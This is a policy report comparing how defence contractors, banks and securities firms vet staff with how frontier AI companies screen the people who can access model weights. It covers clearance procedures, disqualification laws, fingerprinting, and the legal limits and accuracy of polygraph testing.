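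### Answering a refusal

A contractor's employee who faces refusal of a security clearance has more rights than most rejected job applicants. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the government must give the employee specific reasons and a chance to reply. The employee can then ask for a hearing, bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine people who have given adverse information, and can appeal if the decision is unfavourable.

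The exceptions are substantial. The government can withhold a confidential informant's identity and give her only a summary of what the informant said, although only the head of the department can then refuse her a clearance. The Secretary of Defense can skip the hearing if national security requires it. These procedures don't cover the withdrawal of interim clearances during an investigation, or access to sensitive compartmented information and special access programmes, which protect some of the most closely guarded secrets.

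Her employer can also end the case, perhaps without meaning to. If the company no longer needs her to have access and no hearing has begun, the proceedings normally stop. She would then have neither a clearance nor a ruling on whether the allegations were true.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The most recent vetting times for contractors' staff come from a DCSA official's presentation to an industry committee, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. The prices are DCSA's published rates for the Defense Department for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. They include adjudication and are the same as the year before.

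| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
| Standard price | $735 | $6,240 |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigator has finished. Hiring more adjudicators or automating the easy decisions would therefore shorten Reyes's wait more than hiring more investigators would. The government has begun to automate the easy decisions.

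Government-wide waits appear shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's quarterly report puts high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, at 148 days in early 2026. That figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, while the contractor figures count all of them. It also combines contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The contractor figures are therefore a better guide to how long an AI company's engineers might wait.

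All of these numbers deserve some caution, because Congress's audit office, GAO, found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). The council's publications also give different figures for the backlog. For the same quarter of 2026, the main report lists 121,000 pending DCSA investigations and the supplement lists more than 152,000, perhaps because they count different kinds of case. The overall pattern of delay is easier to trust. GAO found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase, and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average each year from 2022 to 2025.

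Neither council publication includes a refusal rate. Even a reliable rate would understate how many people the system keeps out, because some people never apply, some withdraw when the questions become uncomfortable, and some cases lapse when the job no longer exists.

Top Secret investigations for 200 people who can copy a model's weights would cost about $1.25 million at DCSA's rates, which is low by the standards of the AI industry. A private company would probably pay more for less thorough checks, since it would have to set up its own investigations and could not search the same records. The eight-month wait is a more serious obstacle, because a developer may train and replace a model in that time.

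### What the contractor still has to do

Once Reyes has her clearance, her employer must watch for trouble and report it. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires every cleared contractor to run an insider-threat programme that gathers and combines relevant information from sources such as security, computer and personnel records. The company must inspect its own security at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify in writing that the inspection took place and that the company is correcting any problems. Government inspectors also visit, sometimes unannounced.

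A defence contractor has to report "adverse information" about cleared employees, meaning anything that reflects badly on their integrity or suggests they might not protect secrets. It can't pass on rumours. The duty continues after an employee leaves, so a contractor can't avoid it by letting a suspect resign quietly. Courts have protected contractors from defamation claims over reports the rules require. An AI company that warned a competitor about a former engineer would have no such rule to rely on.

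Reyes must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. The Department of Defense (2020) added these government requirements for people with clearances when it turned the industrial security manual into a regulation. Her employer must separately report any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting her.

A dishonest employee can ignore all this, but failing to report a foreign tie is itself a ground for revoking a clearance, so the government can act without proving espionage. If Alfozan had held a clearance that required him to report his alleged messages with a Saudi royal, he could have lost his access just for concealing them. At an AI company without a similar rule, the same messages might not break any rule.

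#### Foreign owners

The government vets the contractor's owners as well as its staff. A company must disclose foreign shareholders, loans and other ties, and report important changes. It can't get a facility clearance while a foreign interest could influence its management in a way that might expose secrets, unless it agrees to measures that remove the risk.

The measures depend on how much power the foreign investor has. If the investor holds too few shares to choose a director, a board resolution barring it from classified information may be enough. If it has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the company may need an agreement that puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director. Stricter agreements cover companies that foreigners own or control. A frontier developer with a foreign sovereign fund as a small shareholder could therefore still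 qualify, though it would have to let officials examine its ownership.

### What the government brings to it

People outside the company that wants to hire Reyes investigate her and decide her case. DCSA conducts more than 95% of federal background investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues, and makes 85% of the government's national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). Its adjudicators lose nothing if denying a clearance means a missile programme has to find another engineer. At an AI company, the people judging a star researcher's file would work for the executives who recruited the researcher, and would know how badly the company wanted that person.

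The government also has information that no employer can buy. SEAD 4 lets adjudicators consider counterintelligence information, including classified reports. If US intelligence has overheard a foreign service discuss recruiting an applicant, an adjudicator may find out, but an AI company checking the applicant's references would not.

Criminal law backs up the vetting. Lying on the questionnaire can bring up to five years in prison, and so can taking classified documents home without permission and intending to keep them there. By contrast, an engineer who takes an AI company's files home may only have broken a contract. To convict the engineer of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors have to prove that the engineer intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed.

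None of this makes the system reliable against every insider. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took the files.

### What an AI company lacks

The main obstacle for an AI company is that clearances exist to protect the government's secrets. Information is classified only if an official has designated it under a presidential order, or if it falls under the special rules for nuclear secrets. The order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The weights of a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers generally don't qualify, although a version trained on classified documents for a military customer might.

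An agency can sponsor a clearance only for someone who needs access to classified information. OpenAI could not submit the names of the engineers who guard its commercial models, even if it offered to pay, because their work doesn't require that access. SEAD 4 also applies to "sensitive positions", where a person could damage national security without seeing any secrets, but only to positions within a federal agency or in support of one.

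A classified contract would help a developer vet only the staff who need classified data to do the work. Suppose the Pentagon hires a developer to adapt a model for intelligence analysts, and twelve engineers need classified data to do it. The company can request clearances for those twelve, but not for the forty engineers who maintain the weights of its public model, because the rules forbid building a cache of cleared employees.

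US defence contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. A foreigner can receive a limited access authorization if a contract urgently needs their rare skills and no suitable US citizen is readily available, but this never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. Naturalised citizens can get clearances, but many researchers at US AI laboratories are not citizens and would be ineligible. Defence contractors can accept this restriction because they already recruit mostly Americans. A frontier developer that applied it to everyone working near its model weights could lose people it cannot replace.

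### AI staff who already have clearances

Some people at AI companies have clearances because they work on classified contracts or came from the government. For those currently working on such contracts, a clearance means that the government has investigated them more deeply than an employer could and continues to run automated checks of their records.

An employee's security clearance doesn't show that the government has considered whether they should have access to a model's weights. The adjudicator was deciding about access to classified information, and the company learns the decision without seeing the file. The company also can't reuse an employee's SF-86 answers to decide who gets access to commercial systems. For a former official who no longer has a cleared job, the clearance may only show that the government trusted them some years ago.

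A facility clearance is weak evidence of how well a developer protects its commercial models. Government inspectors examine how a company protects classified information, and a company could do that very well while leaving its main code repository open to thousands of employees. The rules forbid contractors to use a facility clearance in advertising, which at least prevents a developer from presenting it to customers as a general certificate of security.

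The reporting duties may also cover a contractor's commercial work. A cleared contractor has to tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage "at any of its locations", and the rule in eCFR does not limit this to classified work. So if a developer with a facility clearance suspected that a foreign agent was copying the weights of its commercial models, it would probably have to report it. Senators Grassley and Banks asked nine AI companies whether they would tell the government in that situation, and some of those companies may already be legally required to. A company could narrow the duty by putting its classified work in a separate subsidiary, so that only the subsidiary held the clearance.

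The rules for reporting adverse information are similar. If a cleared engineer copied model weights to a personal drive, the company would probably have to report it to DCSA, because the copying reflects on the engineer's integrity. If an uncleared colleague did the same thing and nothing pointed to espionage or sabotage, these rules would not require a report.

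## How do banks and securities firms screen staff, and how do AI companies compare?

US banks and securities firms check their own recruits, much as AI companies do, but federal law bars many people with convictions for dishonesty from working in finance. Employers in finance can also obtain FBI criminal records. AI companies have no duty to reject people with such convictions and cannot obtain those records. A similar law for AI would cost little and close some gaps, but it would rarely stop a researcher recruited by a foreign state, because such a person usually has no criminal record.

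### Whom a bank may not hire

Under Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a US bank whose deposits are insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) may not employ anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering, or let them own or control the bank, unless the FDIC consents in writing. The ban also covers people who avoided a conviction by entering a diversion programme.

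The statute, in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, binds the applicant as well as the bank. Anyone who knowingly breaks it faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation, up to five years in prison, or both. Before 1989, the maximum penalty was $100 a day.

"Dishonesty" here mostly means cheating, defrauding or wrongfully taking property, so an assault conviction would not normally count. The bank could still turn that applicant away, but Section 19 would not require it to. The law is strictest about certain financial crimes, including bank fraud, embezzlement from a bank and money laundering, for which the FDIC can't consent for ten years unless it persuades the sentencing court to allow an exception.

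The FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024), the rule that applies Section 19 to about 4,600 insured institutions, requires a "reasonable, documented inquiry" into each applicant's history. A bank may make a conditional offer, but the applicant can't start work until the bank establishes that Section 19's ban doesn't apply. This is stricter than the defence system, which often lets people start with interim access.

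The rule lets each bank decide how to inquire. Foreign convictions count, and the FDIC suggests that a bank hiring someone from abroad ask about offences in that country. If the country forbids such checks, the bank can note this in its file and proceed. A bank can therefore meet its duty while knowing little about an applicant's life abroad. This would matter more at an AI company, because so many of its researchers grew up abroad.

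The ban usually does not cover independent contractors unless they influence how the bank is run. An AI law with the same wording would leave out many data labellers and vendors' engineers.

### How the FDIC grants consent

Either the applicant or the bank can ask for the FDIC's consent once the applicant has completed their sentence. The FDIC relies mainly on the FBI's record of the applicant's arrests and convictions, and sends the applicant a copy to check for errors. It then considers the applicant's age at the time, how long ago the offence was, any evidence of rehabilitation, and how the offence relates to the job. The applicant has to show that the FDIC should approve.

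If the FDIC consents to a bank employing someone, that consent can cover other jobs at the same bank, but the bank needs new consent if the person's security-related duties change significantly. An AI company could apply the same rule to a researcher who moves from querying a model to handling its weights. An applicant the FDIC turns down can ask for a hearing, and normally has to wait a year before reapplying.

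The FDIC rarely refuses an application. According to its *Fair Hiring in Banking Act Report to Congress* (2024), the agency acted on 345 substantially complete applications in the five years before the law changed in December 2022. It approved 276 and denied none. The FDIC returned the other 69 or the applicants withdrew them, in some cases because they expected a denial. The process therefore kept some people out without formally denying them, and it presumably discouraged others from applying.

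### What Congress and the FDIC relaxed

The old rule produced some absurd results. In 2012 Wells Fargo dismissed Richard Eggers, a 68-year-old customer-service worker in Iowa, over a 1963 conviction for using a cardboard dime in a washing machine. The Fair Hiring in Banking Act of 2022 removed most cases like his. Section 19 no longer covers:

- offences at least seven years old
- offences for which the person went to prison and left at least five years ago
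- offences committed at 21 or younger, once 30 months have passed since sentencing
- convictions that a court has expunged or sealed
- drug possession, misdemeanours more than a year old, and minor offences such as shoplifting or fare evasion after a year

The time limits in the first three exceptions don't help people who committed the financial crimes on the ten-year list. The FDIC acknowledges that the limits also sometimes let someone who served a short prison sentence return to banking sooner than someone who committed the same crime and avoided prison.

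The FDIC has since loosened its definition of a minor offence. From January 2026, a simple theft can qualify if the value was no more than $1,225, up from $1,000, and other offences can qualify if the maximum possible fine is no more than $3,500, up from $2,500. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* presents both changes as corrections for inflation.

Applications almost disappeared after the 2022 Act. In the next two years the FDIC handled only twelve substantially complete applications, and ten turned out not to need its consent. It approved one, and the remaining applicant withdrew after a regional office prepared to recommend denial.

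It is harder to say whether the looser rule has made banks less safe. One commenter on the 2024 rule suggested that the FDIC collect figures on bank employees who reoffend. The agency declined because collecting them from thousands of banks would be impractical. Without those figures, the FDIC can't show how many thefts the old ban prevented or the new exceptions have allowed.

### Fingerprints in the securities industry

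Securities firms came under a separate law after a wave of thefts in the late 1960s. Share certificates were paper, so employees could carry them out of the building, and organised crime profited from trading in stolen ones. Witnesses told a Senate subcommittee that firms had no easy way to identify risky staff, according to the *Supporting Statement* (2024) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the industry. Congress responded by requiring fingerprint checks. The SEC put the requirement into effect in 1976 as Rule 17f-2.

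The rule covers partners, directors, officers and employees at brokers, dealers and several other kinds of firm. A new employee gives fingerprints to the firm, which sends them to the FBI through an industry body. The industry body returns any criminal history to the firm, which decides how to respond within the disqualification rules.

Employees are exempt from fingerprinting if they don't sell securities, don't have regular access to securities, money or the original records of either, and don't directly supervise anyone who does either. A firm that uses this exemption must write down which jobs are exempt and how it keeps employees who haven't been fingerprinted away from the securities, money and records (eCFR's *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel*).

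The SEC estimates that about 4,480 firms submit 289,780 fingerprint cards a year. This is only a rough guide, because the SEC (2018) published the same figures six years earlier.

Even so, large firms have neglected the rule for years. Barclays Capital agreed to pay $1.25 million for failing to fingerprint and screen 2,317 employees abroad on time, according to FX News Group's *Barclays Capital to pay $1.25M fine for failing to fingerprint associated persons*. That is about $540 per person. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures* describes another firm whose written procedures did not require fingerprinting for certain staff at affiliates outside the United States and Canada. The firm did not finish correcting its failures within those two countries until January 2023. In both cases, the people the firm missed were not registered brokers. AI companies could easily make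 the same mistake with overseas offices and support staff.

### Disqualification and the register of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, oversees US brokerage firms. It enforces "statutory disqualification", a legal ban on working for such a firm. The ban applies for ten years after a conviction for any felony or for some misdemeanours. A felony assault conviction that would not trigger Section 19 at a bank would therefore disqualify someone from working at a brokerage. Certain court injunctions also disqualify people, however old the injunction is. FINRA can still let a disqualified person join or stay at a firm after an "eligibility proceeding".

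People who must register with FINRA, such as brokers who deal with customers, go through a fuller investigation. Under Rule 3110(e), which FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-05* explains, a firm must look into a candidate's "good character, business reputation, qualifications and experience" before applying to register them. The application, Form U4, includes the candidate's past addresses, jobs, other businesses and any unpaid court judgments.

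The firm must contact the candidate's employers from the past three years. It must also search public records nationally for crimes, bankruptcies, judgments and liens, and finish verifying the form within 30 days of filing it. If it can't verify something, it should record why. When the rule took effect in 2015, FINRA had negotiated a price of $10 to $13 per applicant for a report that combined criminal and financial records.

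When a broker leaves, the firm files a Form U5, and the next firm has to read it. The form goes into a central database, which also supplies data to BrokerCheck, a public website where investors can look up brokers. A broker who leaves under suspicion therefore finds it hard to hide this from a new employer. An AI researcher who leaves under suspicion may be able to hide it easily, because former employers often confirm only a job title and dates for fear of a defamation suit.

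### What an employer gains from such a law

Banks and brokers benefit from these rules, though they also complain about them. A bank that turns away a candidate under Section 19 doesn't lose that person to a rival bank, because the rival is also barred from hiring them.

A second benefit is access to FBI records, which the fingerprinting law gives to securities firms and a separate 1972 law gives to insured banks. Other private employers have to search scattered court records, usually by name. A fingerprint check can find a candidate's record under a different name and rule out records that belong to someone else with the same name.

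The law also protects the employer in court. A company whose criminal-record policy excludes far more people of one race than another may have to prove that the policy is necessary. In *Williams v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2018), former employees with disqualifying convictions sued on this ground, and a federal appeals court accepted the bank's defense that it was complying with Section 19. An AI company with the same policy would have to justify it without such a law to rely on. The protection is narrow, though, and would not help a bank that rejected someone because of relatives in China.

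### Would these laws have caught the known AI cases?

The criminal record checks that banks and securities firms use probably would not have flagged Linwei Ding, Xuechen Li or Abdulrahman Alfozan at hiring. Nothing in the public accounts of their cases suggests that any of them had a conviction when he joined his company.

If Ding's conviction survives his appeal, Section 19 would probably bar him from banking, because stealing trade secrets seems to fit the definition of wrongfully taking property. The ban would end around 2030, seven years after the thefts proved at his trial. Until then, an AI company probably wouldn't need a statute to find out about him, because newspapers covered his case.

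Fingerprint checks would give limited protection against North Korean workers. The FBI would find no record for someone who had never had contact with US police, just as it would find none for most honest applicants, so a worker using a stolen name would pass. The checks would help mainly by making the applicant appear in person to have the prints taken. Even then, a paid helper could go instead, unless the company checked that the person who gave the prints was the one doing the work.

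Form U4 is a more promising precedent than the criminal-record check because it covers outside businesses. A firm must amend the form within 30 days of learning of a change. A similar disclosure duty, like the SL5 draft's limits on second jobs, would have let Google act on Ding's company in China without first proving theft.

### The case for an AI statute

Congress could require the largest developers, defined by computing power and revenue as in California's SB 53, to fingerprint everyone with privileged access. It could adapt Rule 17f-2, which already classifies employees by what they have access to, by replacing "securities" and "monies" with model weights and the systems that protect them. The rule's provision on supervisors would then cover managers who never open a weights file but direct the people who do. Companies would also have to record who is exempt and how they prevent those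 people from gaining access, and for AI companies that record might be more valuable than the fingerprints.

Fingerprinting staff would cost AI companies little. The SEC assumes that each fingerprint card takes half an hour of staff time at $310 an hour. At that rate, fingerprinting 200 people who can copy a model's weights would cost $31,000 before any FBI fees, compared with about $1.25 million for the same number of Top Secret investigations.

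A register of departures could help even more. Suppose a developer dismisses an engineer for copying weights to a personal drive, but doesn't sue or call the police because it wants to avoid publicity. If the engineer applies to a competitor the next week, the competitor may have no reason to ask about the dismissal, but it would if developers had to file a version of Form U5.

Such a law would also set a minimum standard that no company could drop to attract talent. It would miss most spies, but a cheap check that stops an occasional thief may still be worth having. Banks, for example, check criminal records even though some embezzlers are first offenders.

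### The case against it

The main objection is that the statute would require checks for criminal records, which would miss the risks that matter most to frontier developers. Section 19 makes sense for banks because a person who has committed fraud may do it again, and because a bank hires many people to handle money. A frontier developer hires far fewer people to handle weights, and it worries most about pressure from a foreign state, resentment, or an offer from a competitor, none of which leaves a criminal record in advance. A company that had met its legal duty might then feel less need to ask harder questions about second jobs and foreign ties.

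The financial industry has little evidence to answer this objection. Its regulators can count applications and fingerprint cards, but the FDIC has decided not to collect figures on reoffending, so nobody can tell how much crime the banking ban, the best-known precedent, prevents. The burden falls on people with old convictions, and Congress has decided in recent years that the ban treated many of them too harshly.

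A register would also be more dangerous in AI than in finance. BrokerCheck is public because investors need to choose a broker. The public has no similar need to look up the engineers who guard a model's weights, and a public list of them would help foreign intelligence services identify targets. Even with a closed register, a company could use a damaging entry to punish a researcher for joining a competitor or reporting a safety problem. AI companies sue one another over departing staff. The register would need rules on evidence and a way to correct false entries.

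Screening AI staff in the same way would require a body to run it. Banks have the FDIC and brokers have FINRA, both with decades of practice, but AI developers have no equivalent. Congress acted on securities after years of large-scale theft, whereas the public record of insider theft at AI companies still contains only a handful of cases.

On balance, the conviction ban is the part of the banking model least worth copying. Congress could give AI companies access to FBI records and create a non-public record of serious misconduct that the people listed could contest. Both would address gaps in AI companies' screening without banning anyone from the industry.

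### Defence, finance and AI side by side

The finance column combines banks with securities firms, whose registered brokers undergo the most thorough checks. Much of the AI column is effectively blank because AI companies disclose so little.

| | Defence contractors | Banks and securities firms | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Only people with a clearance may see classified information | Certain convictions bar a person; securities firms must also take fingerprints | No US duty to screen staff for access to commercial models; signatories of the EU's voluntary Code commit to background checks for access to unreleased weights |
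| Depth | Finances, foreign ties, conduct and records; interviews for Top Secret | Mainly criminal records; for brokers, also character, past employers and financial records | Mostly undisclosed |
| Access to government records | Officials search criminal, financial-crime and intelligence files; the employer learns the decision | The employer can receive FBI criminal records | No special access; court records and commercial reports |
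| Repetition | Continuous automated checks and a duty to report changes | Mostly at hiring; brokers again when they change firms, with updates to Form U4 in between | Mostly undisclosed |
| Appeal | Reasons, a hearing and an appeal, with exceptions | A hearing after an FDIC denial; eligibility proceedings at FINRA | No special procedure; ordinary employment law |
| Public disclosure | Published criteria and overall statistics; individual files stay private | BrokerCheck for brokers; no similar register for ordinary bank staff | General statements about security; no register |

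## Can an AI company use lie detectors?

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars private AI companies in the United States from using lie detectors to screen applicants or make routine checks on staff. A company may ask an employee to take a polygraph while it investigates a specific loss, such as a theft of model weights, but only if it already has grounds to suspect that person. The ban probably does little to weaken AI companies' security, because if they tested thousands of mostly honest people, most of those who failed would be innocent.

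### Where the 2026 advice came from

In November 2026, reports circulated that security advisers were recommending polygraphs for AI staff. The advice seems to come from one man, Michael Evanoff, chief security officer at the physical security company Verkada. *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he urges companies "with national security implications" to check a recruit's background, finances and social media, and sometimes to add a polygraph. Evanoff used to be assistant secretary for diplomatic security at the State Department which, as a federal employer, is exempt from the Employee Polygraph Protection Act.

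Eight days later the Chinese business site Huxiu repeated the advice in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article about insider-threat hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic. The article credits Evanoff but treats his list as what anyone joining an AI company should expect. The job adverts it describes mention log analysis and "sensitive interviews", but not polygraphs.

A frontier developer that followed Evanoff's advice on polygraphs when hiring in California would break federal law.

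### What the Act bans

By the mid-1980s, according to a common estimate, private employers were giving about two million polygraph tests a year, many of them to applicants for jobs in shops and banks. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reported in 1983 that there was very little scientific evidence that the tests worked for screening. People were losing jobs over results they had no good way to dispute. Congress stopped most private employers from using the tests but let the government keep using them. *Polygraphs and Leaks* (Aftergood, 2012) recounts that President Reagan, who signed the Act, had himself ordered agencies in 1983 to prepare to use polygraphs on staff with access to classified information.

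Under the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, an employer may not require, request or suggest a lie detector test, or punish anyone for refusing one. It also may not use, accept or ask about the results of any lie detector test. The rule on results matters to companies that recruit from the CIA and FBI. On the Act's wording, an interviewer can't ask a former intelligence officer whether she passed her agency's polygraph, and shouldn't take the result into account if she volunteers it.

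An employer can't avoid the ban by having employees sign a consent form, because they can't waive their rights under the Act except in a signed settlement of a pending claim. Under the Labor Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, testing employees abroad doesn't avoid the ban either if the paperwork is prepared in the United States. The ban protects employees of every nationality.

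The Act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or any similar device that someone uses to give an opinion on a person's honesty. Written and oral "honesty tests" don't count, even if a machine scores them. This leaves an interesting question about AI. Software that judges honesty from a candidate's voice or facial expressions is probably a lie detector under the Act. A language model that grades typed answers to an integrity questionnaire probably isn't, though the rules date from 1991 and their authors can't have had such a thing in mind. (Critics say that AI analysis of speech or faces for this purpose has no scientific backing anyway, according to Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*.)

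The maximum civil penalty is $26,262, according to the Department of Labor. It did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left officials without the inflation figure they needed (Federal Register, 2026). That fine is very small for a frontier developer, and lawsuits are a bigger risk. An applicant or employee has three years to sue for the job, lost wages and benefits, and can also sue on behalf of others in the same position. Because AI researchers earn high salaries, lost wages alone could reach millions of dollars.

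### Who is exempt

The exemptions, in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024), mostly miss AI developers.

Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees. A developer does not become a government employer by selling to one.

The federal government may also test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes. The exemption covers contractors of the Defense Department, the main intelligence agencies and the FBI, and those doing nuclear defence work for the Energy Department. Another provision covers consultants whose duties involve Top Secret information. In every case the government has to give the test, so a developer with a Pentagon contract still can't hire an examiner to test its own staff.

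The Defense Department exemption is surprisingly broad. The FBI's version applies only to people working on the FBI's contract, but the Pentagon's covers "any employee of any contractor". Read literally, it would let the government polygraph an engineer who looks after a developer's commercial weights, if some other part of the company worked for the Pentagon. But the exemption only removes the Act's ban, so the government would still have to follow its own rules on whom it tests, which generally concern people with access to its secrets. It is unclear whether the company could act on the result, because the exemption covers giving the test and does not mention an employer's use of the result.

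Security firms may polygraph applicants for jobs guarding certain things, including "proprietary information". The firm's main business has to be security, so an AI developer doesn't qualify, but a guard company it hires might. The guards could therefore be polygraphed when they apply, but the developer's own engineers could not, even those who can copy the model weights.

Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may give lie detector tests to applicants who would have direct access to the drugs, and to employees during an investigation. An AI company could use this exemption only if it also made or distributed such drugs, and even then it would not cover the people who handle model weights.

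### Investigating a theft of weights

The remaining exemption is open to any private employer. Suppose a developer learns from its logs that someone copied a model's weights to an outside server, and that twelve engineers had access to the files.

The company has a specific incident to investigate, as the exemption requires. It couldn't have tested staff just to find out whether anyone had stolen anything. The loss must also be economic. A theft of weights should qualify even if the thief copied the file and left the original, because the Act expressly includes misappropriation and industrial espionage.

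The company can't test all twelve engineers. It can ask only those who had access and whom it reasonably suspects, and under the Labor Department's rules access alone doesn't create reasonable suspicion. Investigators then find that the copying used the security key of an engineer called Novak, and that he had given a false reason for requesting access that night, so the company can now ask him to take a test.

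The company must give Novak a written statement at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. It must identify the loss, describe his access and explain in detail why the company suspects him. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign the statement, and the company must keep a copy for three years. The exemption covers only polygraphs, not voice stress analysers. Novak can consult a lawyer, see the questions beforehand and stop the test at any time. The examiner can't ask about his religion, politics or sex life.

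A possible thief who receives the notice also learns that the company suspects him, so a sensible company would cut off his access and preserve his devices before giving it to him.

If Novak fails or refuses the test, the company can't dismiss him for that without "additional supporting evidence". According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adverse employment action under ongoing investigation exemption*, this includes anything he admits before, during or after the test, as well as the evidence of his access and the grounds for suspecting him. The company needed those last two before it could ask him to take the test, so the requirement protects him less than it seems to. The procedural rules protect him better, because if the company skipped a required step, it can't rely on the test result or his refusal, however much other evidence it has.

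It may not need either. A company that can prove Novak used his key and lied about why can normally dismiss him for that.

The company could also report the theft and leave any polygraph to the police. It can give Novak time off to take the police test, or let the police test him on company premises, but it can't pay for the test or receive the results. If the company runs its own test, it can pass on an admission of a crime to the government, but it can't send the results to a competitor that is thinking of hiring him.

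### California's limit

The federal Act leaves stricter state laws in force, and California has one. Section 432.2 of its Labor Code forbids private employers to demand or require a lie detector test as a condition of getting or keeping a job. An employer may still request a test where federal law allows, but must first tell the person about this protection in writing.

The state law matters most if Novak refuses the test. Under the federal Act, the company could count his refusal against him if it had supporting evidence. In California, dismissing him for refusing would in effect make the test a condition of keeping his job, so the company would be much safer relying on the logs.

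### How well polygraphs work

In the usual method, the examiner compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question. One is about the matter under investigation, such as "Have you given secrets to a foreign government?" The other is meant to make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?" The theory is that a guilty person reacts more strongly to the first and an innocent person to the second. But an innocent person may also react strongly to the first, knowing that it could end their career. The psychologist David Lykken argued that no set of bodily reactions is unique to lying, according to FAS's *David Lykken and the Polygraph*.

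The most thorough review is still *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council found 57 studies good enough to measure accuracy. Nearly all were about specific incidents, and many used mock crimes in a laboratory. The council scored accuracy as the chance that the test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median score was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies.

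Polygraphs detect lies much better than chance when the people tested have not trained to beat them. The council thought they would be less accurate in screening, where the questions are vaguer and the examiner doesn't know what the person might have done. It concluded that their accuracy was too low for federal agencies to rely on them in screening employees.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, two psychologists and long-standing critics of the polygraph, reviewed the later studies in 2019 and found that the council's conclusions still held. A more favourable 2011 survey by the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, put accuracy at about 85% for tests that cover several issues at once, excluding inconclusive results. The association has an interest in reporting high accuracy, but even 85% is too low for screening.

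### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council illustrated the problem with an imaginary agency of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. It assumed a test that scores 0.90, slightly better than the medians it had found. The agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing.

| Where the agency sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
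|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| High, to spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, the agency catches eight of the ten spies but also accuses 1,598 innocent people, about 200 for each spy caught. With the high threshold, it accuses far fewer people, but eight spies keep their jobs and can cite a passed test.

The trouble comes from how rare spies are. The low threshold wrongly fails 16% of innocent people, which might sound tolerable, but 16% of 9,990 people is a crowd, and 80% of ten is eight. In general, if a share *p* of staff are spies, and the test fails a share *d* of the spies and a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of failures who really are spies is

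*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.001, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, which gives 0.005, or one in 200. Even a test that was right 99% of the time about both groups would catch all or nearly all of the ten spies but wrongly fail about 100 other people.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer with 200 engineers who can copy its weights, one of whom is a thief. The low threshold would probably catch the thief, along with about 32 honest colleagues. The company would have to suspend or investigate a sixth of the people who know how to run its most sensitive systems.

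The problem of false alarms applies to every other screening test as well, including credit reports, questions about foreign ties and alerts about unusual downloads. But a company can often clear up a strange download with a short conversation. It's much harder to clear someone who has failed a lie detector question about espionage, because there may be no record that proves they aren't a spy.

Novak's test would be more informative because the company has already narrowed down the suspects. Suppose that, based on the logs, there is a 50% chance he took the weights. With the same error rates, failing the test would raise that probability to about 83%, and passing would lower it to about 19%. Either result would be useful evidence, though not conclusive. The Act's exemption for investigating specific losses therefore makes rough statistical sense.

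Another kind of test, which Lykken favoured, checks whether a person knows details of the crime. The examiner might name five file-hosting services and watch whether Novak reacts most to the one the thief used. An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of doing so on each such question, and about a one-in-15,600 chance of doing so on six in a row, provided he has no way to know the answers. The Act makes this test somewhat harder to use, because the written statement has to describe the incident in detail. The company would need to find enough details that it could lawfully leave out.

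### Deterrence and confessions

Federal agencies have read the council's review and still use polygraphs. They mainly argue that the test can be useful even if it doesn't detect lies, since some people confess when faced with it and others never apply because they expect it. One expert interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) said polygraphs are most effective at prompting confessions, rather than at detecting lies. Agencies can add that a failed test normally leads to more investigation rather than an arrest.

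People do make admissions in polygraph sessions, sometimes to serious crimes, and an admission that investigators can confirm is valuable however poor the chart is. At the Defense Department's price for a Top Secret investigation, investigating all 1,606 people who failed in the council's example would cost about $10 million, or $1.25 million for each of the eight spies. A government might well pay that. But the money would find the spies only if the second investigation could tell them from the other 1,598 people, and if investigators had a reliable way to do that, they wouldn't need the polygraph.

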